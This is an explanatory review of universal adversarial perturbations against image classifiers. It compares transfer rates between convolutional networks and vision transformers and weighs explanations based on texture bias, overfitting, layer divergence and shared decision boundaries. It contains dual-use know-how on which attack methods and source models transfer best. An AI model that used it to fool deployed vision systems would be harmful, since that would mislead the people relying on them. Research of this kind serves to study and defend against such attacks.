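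### Shape-trained networks are just as vulnerable

If texture bias makes networks vulnerable to UAPs, training them to use shape should protect them. Co and colleagues tested this on three ResNet-50 models from Geirhos and colleagues, one trained on ordinary ImageNet, one on Stylized-ImageNet and one on both, along with an ordinary VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. They computed a pattern on each network with a budget of 10, using the same 50,000 validation images to make the patterns and to test them.

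What they call the fooling rate is the share of images that the network gets wrong with the pattern added, which is an error rate in the terms used here. The first row gives the error rate without a pattern, where they report it:

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, both | ResNet-50, Stylized | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9% | 25.4% | 39.8% | – | – |
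| ResNet-50, ImageNet | **92.5%** | 63.3% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-50, both | 86.9% | **91.7%** | 70.0% | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized | 56.5% | 69.9% | **92.4%** | 60.2% | 50.5% |
| VGG-19 | 50.1% | 38.7% | 44.6% | **93.9%** | 44.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.0% | 51.1% | 49.9% | 71.0% | **88.5%** |

The Stylized-ImageNet model was about as vulnerable to its own pattern as the ordinary model was to its own, with error rates of 92.4% and 92.5% respectively. A UAP can therefore work without texture bias, at least as the cue-conflict test measures it. Co and colleagues concluded that training on Stylized-ImageNet moves the vulnerability to a different set of features rather than removing it.

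The transfer results are more favourable to the texture explanation. The pattern from the ordinary ResNet-50 raised the Stylized-ImageNet model's error rate by only 8.5 points, from 39.8% on clean images to 48.3%. The same pattern produced error rates of 68.2% on VGG-19 and 59.3% on DenseNet-121, two models that Co and colleagues describe as comparable to ResNet-50 in clean accuracy. Changing the training images thus reduced transfer more than changing the design did. The Stylized-ImageNet model's own pattern fooled it very well, so the weak transfer can't be explained by that model being hard to fool in general.

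A fourth ResNet-50, trained on both collections and then given extra training on ordinary ImageNet alone, supports this reading. The ordinary model's pattern produced an error rate of 81.9% on this network, compared with 63.3% on the version without the extra training. Co and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the network rely again on features from ordinary photographs.

The best source was the model trained on both collections. Its pattern produced error rates about 11 points higher on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 than the ordinary ResNet-50's pattern, although its white-box rate was slightly lower. Co and colleagues think this model had learned more general features, so a pattern made on it may have relied less on details that other networks lack. If so, training the source on more varied textures is another way to reduce overfitting to it.

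### Do ImageNet networks really rely on texture?

Critics of the cue-conflict test argue that its images favour texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture in these images covers the background as well as the object. When the researchers made the background white and then gradually restored the texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly.

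*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. It adds that the texture in the images also contains colour and pieces of shape, and that the people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Instead of setting two cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To remove global shape they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to remove local shape they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid. To reduce texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour they turned the image grey. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

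| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With less texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Removing local shape lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. This reliance was much weaker after modern training, so the architecture alone doesn't determine it.

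However, they did not suppress the cues equally. By their own measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in an image, while the filter left about 52% of the texture. This imbalance could explain some of the difference between the two columns. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which may themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce each cue and can add artefacts.

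Earlier work on unaltered photographs points the other way. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, gave networks pictures containing only textures and found that the networks labelled over 25,000 of them as objects with more than 96% confidence. They then assigned a texture to each ImageNet validation image and found that accuracy differed by up to 66% between images with the usual texture for their class and images with another one. The second finding is partly circular because they identified each image's texture from the network's own output, so an image that the network mistakes for a honeycomb will tend to be assigned a honeycomb texture. People agreed with the assigned texture 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The first finding doesn't have this problem and is more relevant to UAPs, because it shows that texture alone can produce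 a confident label.

The dispute matters less for universal perturbations than it may seem. Burgert and colleagues distinguish the cues a network needs to classify ordinary photographs from those that determine its answer when cues conflict. A UAP creates such a conflict by laying one repeated pattern over a whole photograph of something else. The cue-conflict images have texture spread over the entire background, which makes them a poor test of everyday classification but a fairly good model of this attack. And a tile of coral contains short curves and edges as well as texture, so a network that relies on local shape could respond to it too.

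### Does differing texture use cause the drop?

There is good evidence that UAPs resemble textures and that networks respond to them as features. It is much less clear that networks differ enough in their use of texture to explain a 32-point gap. Co and colleagues showed that a large change in training images can greatly reduce transfer between two copies of ResNet-50. But all the networks in the 2017 and 2025 matrices learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their use of texture probably differs less.

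Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that all the designs they trained on ImageNet were biased toward texture, and that design had only a small effect on the strength of the bias. How the training images were varied had a larger effect. Adding colour changes, blur and noise, cropping less and training for longer raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5% to 62.2%. Copies of one network could therefore differ in how much they use texture if they were trained differently, which might contribute to the uneven results when researchers re-ran the 2017 algorithm. Hermann and colleagues' models would also allow a cleaner test than Stylized-ImageNet, since they change the balance between texture and shape without introducing painting styles.

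If differences in texture bias caused the gap, patterns should transfer better between networks with similar texture shares in the cue-conflict test. As a rough check, the table compares each pair's difference in texture share with its 2017 transfer rate, averaged over both directions. The transfer rates for AlexNet are from CaffeNet, and those for ResNet are from ResNet-152, for which Geirhos and colleagues report a similar bias to ResNet-50's.

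| Pair | Difference in texture share, in points | Mean transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and ResNet | 4.9 | 55.2% |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet | 9.1 | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet and AlexNet | 11.7 | 45.8% |
| VGG-16 and GoogLeNet | 14.0 | 47.9% |
| AlexNet and ResNet | 20.8 | 47.2% |
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 25.7 | 47.9% |

The most similar pair has the highest transfer rate, but the rates for the other five pairs are almost the same even though the difference in texture share nearly triples across them. Overall preference for texture is evidently a poor predictor of transfer. Two networks could prefer texture equally but respond to different textures, and the cue-conflict test can't detect that. Zhang, Benz and colleagues' correlations could detect it if someone calculated them for the same pattern on its source network and on an unseen one. If the texture explanation is right, the pattern's scores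 would dominate on the source network, but the photograph's would dominate on the unseen one.

For now, the clearest evidence against texture as the main cause comes from Co and colleagues' ordinary networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which learned from the same photographs. In the cue-conflict test, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, both chose texture about four times out of five. Yet the ResNet-50 pattern produced an error rate 24 points lower on VGG-19 than on ResNet-50, and the VGG-19 pattern produced an error rate 44 points lower on ResNet-50 than on VGG-19.

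## Two tests of the explanations: lopsided transfer and transformers

All four explanations can account for a gap of about 30 points between ordinary convolutional networks, so we can't use the average gap to choose between them. They differ more on whether transfer between two networks is equally easy in both directions, and on what happens when the unseen network is a vision transformer, which uses few or no convolutions.

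### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | From A to B compared with B to A | Between convolutional networks and transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Partly shared decision boundaries | Equal, unless one network is easier to fool in general | Low in both directions if the boundaries have little in common |
| Overfitting to the source | Better from the source that the attack fits less closely | Low, but higher with attacks that fit the source less closely |
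| Layers that diverge with depth | Equal, because layer similarity is the same both ways | Low in both directions, with hybrid designs in between |
| Textures and dominant labels | Easier towards the network that relies more on texture | Lower towards transformers, if they rely less on fine texture |

The shared-boundary account predicts equal transfer because the angle between two networks' sensitive directions is the same whichever network comes first. Differences in how easily networks change their labels can still make transfer lopsided. None of the four explanations is mainly about this general fragility, so it has to be separated from them. A simple model of the fooling rate from network i to network j is

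rᵢⱼ ≈ m + sᵢ + tⱼ, with an extra g when i = j

Here m is the overall level, sᵢ measures how good network i is as a source, tⱼ measures how easy network j is to fool, and g is the added advantage of attacking the network the pattern came from. Both means in the transfer gap weight every network equally as a source and as a target, so s and t cancel and the gap equals g. In this model, an easily fooled target makes transfer lopsided but can't produce the 32-point average gap.

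### The easy direction reversed

A network's source average is the mean transfer rate of its pattern on the other networks. Its target average is the mean rate at which the other networks' patterns fool it. These are the averages from the original 2017 matrix and from the DM-UAP matrix of Zhang and colleagues:

| | Source, 2017 | Target, 2017 | Source, 2025 | Target, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 62.4% | 48.3% | 62.7% | 81.7% |
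| VGG-19 | 61.3% | 48.1% | 65.2% | 79.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 42.9% | 51.3% | 69.1% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.1% | 52.5% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| CaffeNet (2017) or AlexNet (2025) | 49.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 51.7% |

In 2017 the two VGGs were the best sources and the hardest targets. By 2025 they were by far the easiest targets, and GoogLeNet had gone from the worst source to the best. ResNet-152 was slightly harder to fool than in 2017, even though the attack was much stronger.

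The change is clearest between VGG-16 and ResNet-152. In 2017, the transfer rate from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 was 16 points higher than in the opposite direction, but with DM-UAP it was 32 points lower.

The direction most likely reversed because the later experiments used different copies of the networks. DM-UAP isn't the cause, because the direction had already reversed when Zhang and colleagues re-ran the 2017 algorithm. Hashemi and colleagues also found the reversed direction in 2020, as did Ye and colleagues with FG-UAP.

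This is hard to explain by design alone. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 each had the same layers in every experiment, but the direction in which perturbations transferred more easily changed.

### How much comes from the source and how much from the target

The source averages make ResNet-152 look like a slightly better source than it is. A network's source average excludes that network as a target, so in the 2025 results VGG-16's average leaves out the easiest target and ResNet-152's leaves out the hardest. A fairer comparison uses only other networks to test the two. It measures how often patterns from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 fool AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and how often patterns from AlexNet and GoogLeNet fool VGG-16 and ResNet-152. CaffeNet replaces AlexNet in the 2017 results, and VGG-19 is left out because it is too similar to VGG-16.

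In the table, positive numbers favour transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, in percentage points:

| | 2017 original | 2025 re-run of the 2017 algorithm | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual difference between the two directions | −16.4 | +17.9 | +31.5 |
| ResNet-152 as a better source | −7.8 | +0.8 | +3.5 |
| VGG-16 as an easier target | −7.2 | +18.6 | +26.7 |

The two parts add up to within 2 points of the actual difference each time, so the simple model fits this pair well. The source and the target contributed about equally in 2017, but the target accounted for about nine tenths of the difference in both later experiments.

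An attack that uses only the predicted labels gives a similar result. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, built patterns without using the source's weights or gradients. At each step, their algorithm picks a set of diagonal stripes, tries adding them to the pattern and subtracting them, and keeps the version that changes more labels. They used 500 images and patterns with a straight-line length of about 4,000, close to the length of a pattern with every entry at +10 or −10. Their success rate counts only images that the network first labelled correctly:

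| Source ↓ / Target → | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **77.4%** | 68.5% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| VGG-19 | 69.7% | **65.1%** | 40.5% | 36.3% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.2% | 55.9% | **40.9%** | 32.9% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.7% | 56.6% | 37.9% | **32.8%** | 32.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 62.9% | 57.3% | 35.6% | 30.0% | **34.6%** |

The five source averages are almost identical, between 46.1% and 47.4%, while the target averages range from 34.4% to 64.6%. VGG-16 was easy to fool whatever the source. Low accuracy on clean images doesn't explain this, since GoogLeNet was the least accurate of the five networks but among the hardest to fool.

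The average transfer gap was only 3.6 points. A small gap is expected if overfitting is the cause, because an attack that uses only labels gets little information about the source network's peculiarities. But the method also builds stripes into every pattern, so its patterns may be similar whichever source network is used. They were also weak on three of the five source networks, which left less room for a gap.

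Texture could explain why the VGGs are fragile, but the evidence is mixed. The 2025 target averages of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet fall in the same order as their texture shares in the cue-conflict test. But ResNet-152 was the hardest target, even though ResNets relied on texture almost as much as VGG-16.

Two studies of perturbations made for single images suggest that how well a network works as a source also depends on more than its architecture. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial image services, reports an earlier finding that perturbations from VGGs transfer widely while those from other networks rarely transfer outside their own family. Against cloud services, however, it found no dominant source architecture. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), source models that had not finished training produced perturbations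 that transferred better. These could even be more effective against a target than perturbations from a source with the same architecture and training procedure as the target.

### When the unseen network is easier to fool than the source

Some patterns work better on an unseen network than on their own source. With PSP-UAP, the method that uses pieces of the pattern as substitute photographs, Lee and colleagues found several cases:

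| Source | Rate on the source | Rate on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4% | 78.4% |

For ResNet-152 the difference is only 2.9 points, and the rates varied by about 1.5 points between runs. The Inception-v3 result is much clearer, because the difference is 13 points and the rates varied by less than one point. The same effect appears with TRM-UAP, the earlier data-free method. Its pattern from ResNet-152 changed 67.5% of that network's labels but 77.2% of VGG-16's.

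Even so, the patterns lost some effectiveness in transfer. VGG-16's own PSP-UAP pattern changed 96.3% of its labels, about 8 points more than the ResNet-152 pattern did. On all nine convolutional networks in the main PSP-UAP experiments, the network's own pattern was the most effective. Comparing a pattern's rate on the target with its rate on the source can therefore hide the transfer loss if the target is fragile enough.

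In the most extreme case, the pattern made on DeiT3, a vision transformer, changed only 9.5% of DeiT3's own labels but an average of 43.1% on five older convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet). A pattern from another network changed 13.9% of DeiT3's labels, so the search on DeiT3 had failed to find a good pattern, and the 9.5% doesn't show that DeiT3 is robust. Lee and colleagues suggest that PSP-UAP did badly on DeiT3 because it works by raising activations in convolutional layers, which transformers mostly lack.

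The 43.1% rate is hard to explain by boundaries that DeiT3 shares with the older networks, because the pattern pushed few images across DeiT3's own boundaries. The rate better supports the idea that many kinds of structured patterns can fool older convolutional networks. That fits the texture explanation, but Lee and colleagues didn't test random patterns on the same networks for comparison.

### Adversarially trained targets

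Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label to perturbed images. Lee and colleagues tested their ResNet-152 pattern on two networks trained with an ensemble version of this method, in which some of the perturbations come from other networks. The pattern changed 19.8% of the labels given by a version of Inception-v3 and 13.1% of those given by a version of Inception-ResNet-v2, which combines Inception modules with shortcut connections.

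PSP-UAP patterns from three other networks changed between 42.3% and 50.7% of labels on an ordinary Inception-v3. The sources differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that adversarial training can more than halve the transfer rate without changing the architecture. The early-layer explanation could account for this only if adversarial training also changed the early layers' features.

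A low rate could mean that these networks resist all small perturbations, or that their weaknesses lie in different directions. Computing patterns on the adversarially trained networks themselves would separate the two possibilities, but Lee and colleagues didn't do this. An attack that uses many source models at once provides some evidence for different weaknesses. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) removed groups of sources in turn. Removing the ordinarily trained sources had little effect on transfer to adversarially trained targets, and vice versa, but removing one family of architectures usually reduced transfer to the other families. The paper concludes that training strategies produce more distinct vulnerabilities than architecture families do.

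### How a vision transformer works

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and treats them as a sequence. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches, and the network turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. The patches then exchange information through self-attention, for which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, give the formula

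A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D), output = AV

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the patch vectors, and D is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The weights in each row of A add up to one and set how much information one patch takes from every other. A patch in one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. ViT is the original design, and DeiT models have essentially the same design but are trained differently. Ti, S, B and L stand for model sizes from tiny to large.

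Two other designs help separate the effects of convolution and attention. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches but mixes their information with fixed learned weights instead of attention. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many features from transformers, including larger filters and an initial division into patches.

### Universal patterns between convolutional networks and transformers

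Ye and colleagues computed FG-UAP patterns, which attack the features just before the final layer, on six convolutional networks and three DeiT models. These are the average fooling rates by type of network:

| Source | Source itself | Other convolutional networks | Other DeiT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 96.2% | 63.1% | 20.4% |
| DeiT | 87.2% | 42.3% | 28.7% |

VGG-16's pattern changed 98.4% of its own labels but only 13.8% of DeiT-B's, a loss of about 85 points. DeiT-B's own pattern changed 85.6% of its labels, so the difference in white-box rates explains at most 13 of those points. Most of the loss has to come from a poor match between the pattern and the target.

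The DeiT patterns fooled convolutional networks more often than they fooled other DeiTs. DeiT-B's changed 56.7% of VGG-16's labels but only 32.8% of DeiT-S's. Convolutional networks are easier to fool, so testing whether similar designs help transfer requires comparing patterns on the same type of target. Convolutional patterns beat DeiT patterns by 20.8 points on convolutional networks, and DeiT patterns beat convolutional ones by 8.3 points on DeiTs. So the type of network matters even after allowing for how easily the targets are fooled, as both the shared-boundary and early-layer explanations predict. The effect among transformers is small, though.

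Ye and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks may share a weakness with one another in a way that attention-based networks do not. Another experiment suggests that transformers do share weaknesses, but that universal attacks don't exploit them well. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) made perturbations tailored to single images on ViT-B, and these fooled ViT-L on 84.7% of images. Those made on ViT-L fooled ViT-B on 90.9%. Universal perturbations reached only 32.7% and 42.1%. The tailored perturbations had a larger budget (16 versus 10), which must explain some of the difference.

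Their main universal test used two ViTs, two MLP-Mixers and four ResNets. The figures below are average error rates, which include images that the network already mislabelled without a pattern:

| Source | Unseen ViTs | Unseen Mixers | Unseen ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 10.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% |
| ViT | 37.4% | 95.7% | 36.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 15.1% | 96.5% | 29.9% |
| ResNet | 12.2% | 95.5% | 55.5% |

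Patterns from ResNets raised the ViTs' error rate by only about 2 points, while patterns from ViTs raised the ResNets' error rate by 27 points. The boundary and layer explanations can account for this difference only if one type of model is more fragile than the other. The texture explanation predicts the direction of the difference if ViTs respond less to fine detail than ResNets do.

Every pattern from every source produced an error rate above 95% on the Mixers, and this apparent extreme fragility is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. ResNet-50 perturbations tailored to single images, with a larger budget of 16, fooled Mixer-B only 28.4% of the time. Mixer-B was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise (47.0% against 39.2%). Benz and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. Without a random pattern as a control, the cause could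 be a problem in how they prepared images for the Mixers, so the figures are weak evidence.

Results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, suggest that a modern design alone doesn't make a pattern work on transformers. Lee and colleagues found that the pattern made on ConvNeXt-B changed 86.6% of that network's labels, 59.5% on the five older convolutional networks and 13.9% on DeiT3. ConvNeXt-B was itself hard to fool with the DeiT3 pattern, which changed only 20.0% of its labels, less than half the average for the older networks. Convolution alone therefore doesn't make a network easy to fool, and newer training or other features of ConvNeXt-B's design may protect it.

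In the opposite direction, Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on four transformers and averaged their fooling rates on the five networks of the DM-UAP matrix:

| Source | SPGD | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.5% | 54.6% |
| ViT-L | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| DeiT-S | 30.9% | 53.1% |
| DeiT-B | 32.8% | 39.5% |

The rate from ViT-B is only about 10 points below DM-UAP's average for transfer between convolutional networks. Replacing SPGD, the plain gradient method, with DM-UAP raised the average rate by 15.7 points for transformer sources and 8.2 points for convolutional ones. This supports the overfitting explanation, since DM-UAP varies the source's weights to make the pattern less specific to those weights. Zhang and colleagues don't give white-box rates for the transformers, so the DM-UAP patterns may also have been stronger in general.

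DeiT-B was the weakest of these four sources, but the best of the three DeiTs in Ye and colleagues' experiment. The ranking of the sources varies between experiments, as it does for the VGGs and ResNets.

### Fine detail and the first layers

One possible reason why transformers resist patterns from convolutional networks is that they respond less to fine detail. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested this by splitting perturbations into coarse and fine parts. They made a perturbation for each image using the network's own weights, then kept only its low frequencies (gradual changes across the image) or only its high frequencies (rapid changes between nearby pixels). The table gives accuracy with a maximum change of about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale:

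| Network | Clean images | Coarse part only | Fine part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B with a ResNet-50 front end | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |

Coarse perturbations affected the ordinary ViT-B and the ResNet about equally, but fine ones did much more damage to the ResNet. Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer made it almost as vulnerable to fine perturbations as the ResNet. Shao and colleagues also found clear edges and lines in the features from the ResNets' first blocks, but hardly any in those from ViT-B's.

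This is some of the best evidence for a version of the early-layer explanation, because the hybrid keeps the transformer blocks and changes what comes before them. It also fits the texture explanation, since fine texture consists mostly of high frequencies. But Shao and colleagues used white-box attacks on single images, so the experiment measures each network's sensitivity, not whether a universal pattern transfers.

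Transfer results for another hybrid design support the same conclusion. *NAT* (2025) trained an attack on individual neurons inside VGG-16. The attack fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, hybrids of convolutions and attention 53.6%, and seven transformers 25.0%. The early-layer explanation predicts this order. With ten attempts instead of one, the rate on transformers rose to 44.9%. More attempts always help somewhat, but the rise suggests that VGG-16 contains features that are useful against transformers and that a single attempt often misses. This is closer to the overfitting explanation, in which the attacker must choose the right weakness from those in the source model.

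Shao and colleagues suggest that perturbations from ViTs transfer better in the other direction because they rely less on fine patterns specific to one model. Wei and colleagues found that gradients through self-attention can also make an attack too specific to its source model. With tailored perturbations from ViT-B, treating the attention weights as fixed while computing the gradient raised the success rate on unseen models from 29.9% to 42.5%. The source network was the same, so the gain came from the change to the attack.

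### Training recipes and attack methods

Convolutional networks and transformers usually differ in more than design. The main ViTs in Benz and colleagues' experiment were first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, while two of the four ResNets were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out all other factors is nearly impossible with public models.

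Training can matter a great deal even when the architecture stays the same. In another white-box test, Shao and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-B with similar accuracy on clean images. With a maximum change of about 0.26, the version pre-trained on ImageNet-21K kept an accuracy of 48.9%. The other kept 63.4%, and it was trained from scratch on ImageNet with a method that looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much.

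The four ResNets of Benz and colleagues allow a small comparison for universal patterns. They had ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each in an ordinary version and in a version that first trained on about 940 million Instagram images with hashtags. Subtracting each network's error rate on clean images gives the average rise caused by the patterns:

| Source and target | Rise in error rate, in points |
|---|---|
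| Same network | 82 |
| Same depth, different training | 47 |
| Different depth, same training | 47 |
| Different depth and different training | 44 |

Changing only the training reduced the effect by about 35 points, as much as changing only the depth. Changing both reduced it by only about 3 points more. Much of the loss therefore seems to occur as soon as the weights change, which favours overfitting over architecture as the explanation. But each average covers only four transfers, the networks of different depths belong to the same family, and the Instagram training changed the images as well as the method. Networks that learn from different images may also use different textures.

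Attacks designed for convolutional networks also complicate comparisons with transformers. In Ye and colleagues' tests, FG-UAP and the older Cosine-UAP had nearly equal white-box rates on ResNet-50, at 96.4% and 95.4%, but reached 85.6% and 69.3% on DeiT-B. A researcher using only Cosine-UAP would have thought DeiT-B much more robust than it is. The failed PSP-UAP search on DeiT3 is a more extreme example.

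This problem affects transformers mainly when they are the source of the patterns. It can't directly explain why patterns from convolutional networks fail on DeiTs, because those patterns worked well on the networks they came from. Differences in features and training are better candidates for explaining that failure.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to train several architectures with several training recipes and compute universal patterns for every combination. VGG-16, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B could each be trained with a basic recipe, with strong colour changes and blur, and with adversarial training. All the models should use the same photographs and labels, and each combination should be trained several times from different random weights.

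| What differs between source and target | What a large transfer loss would favour |
|---|---|
| Only the starting weights | Overfitting to the source's weights |
| Only the training recipe | Differences in learned features, including textures |
| Only the architecture | Differences in layers and boundaries that come from design |

The baseline for the other comparisons is the drop in fooling rate between copies of a network that differ only in their starting weights. If that drop were already about 30 points, architecture would explain little of the drop between different networks. Testing each network's pattern on the other, and comparing the result with that of the target's own pattern, would separate poor transfer from a target that is hard to fool. Comparing transformers with convolutional networks would also require an attack that works about equally well on both.

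To test the texture explanation, the recipes would also need to change how much a network relies on texture while keeping its accuracy similar. To test the early-layer explanation, researchers could give a ViT and a ResNet the same fixed first layers and see whether transfer improves. If the shared-boundary explanation is right, the overlap between two networks' sensitive directions should predict the transfer rate after controlling for the target's fragility.

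Parts of this design already exist for perturbations made for single images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, using two as sources and 100 as targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assembled 36 architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training, and chose sources and targets to separate the effects of architecture, training and model size. A practical first step would be to compute universal patterns on networks like these.
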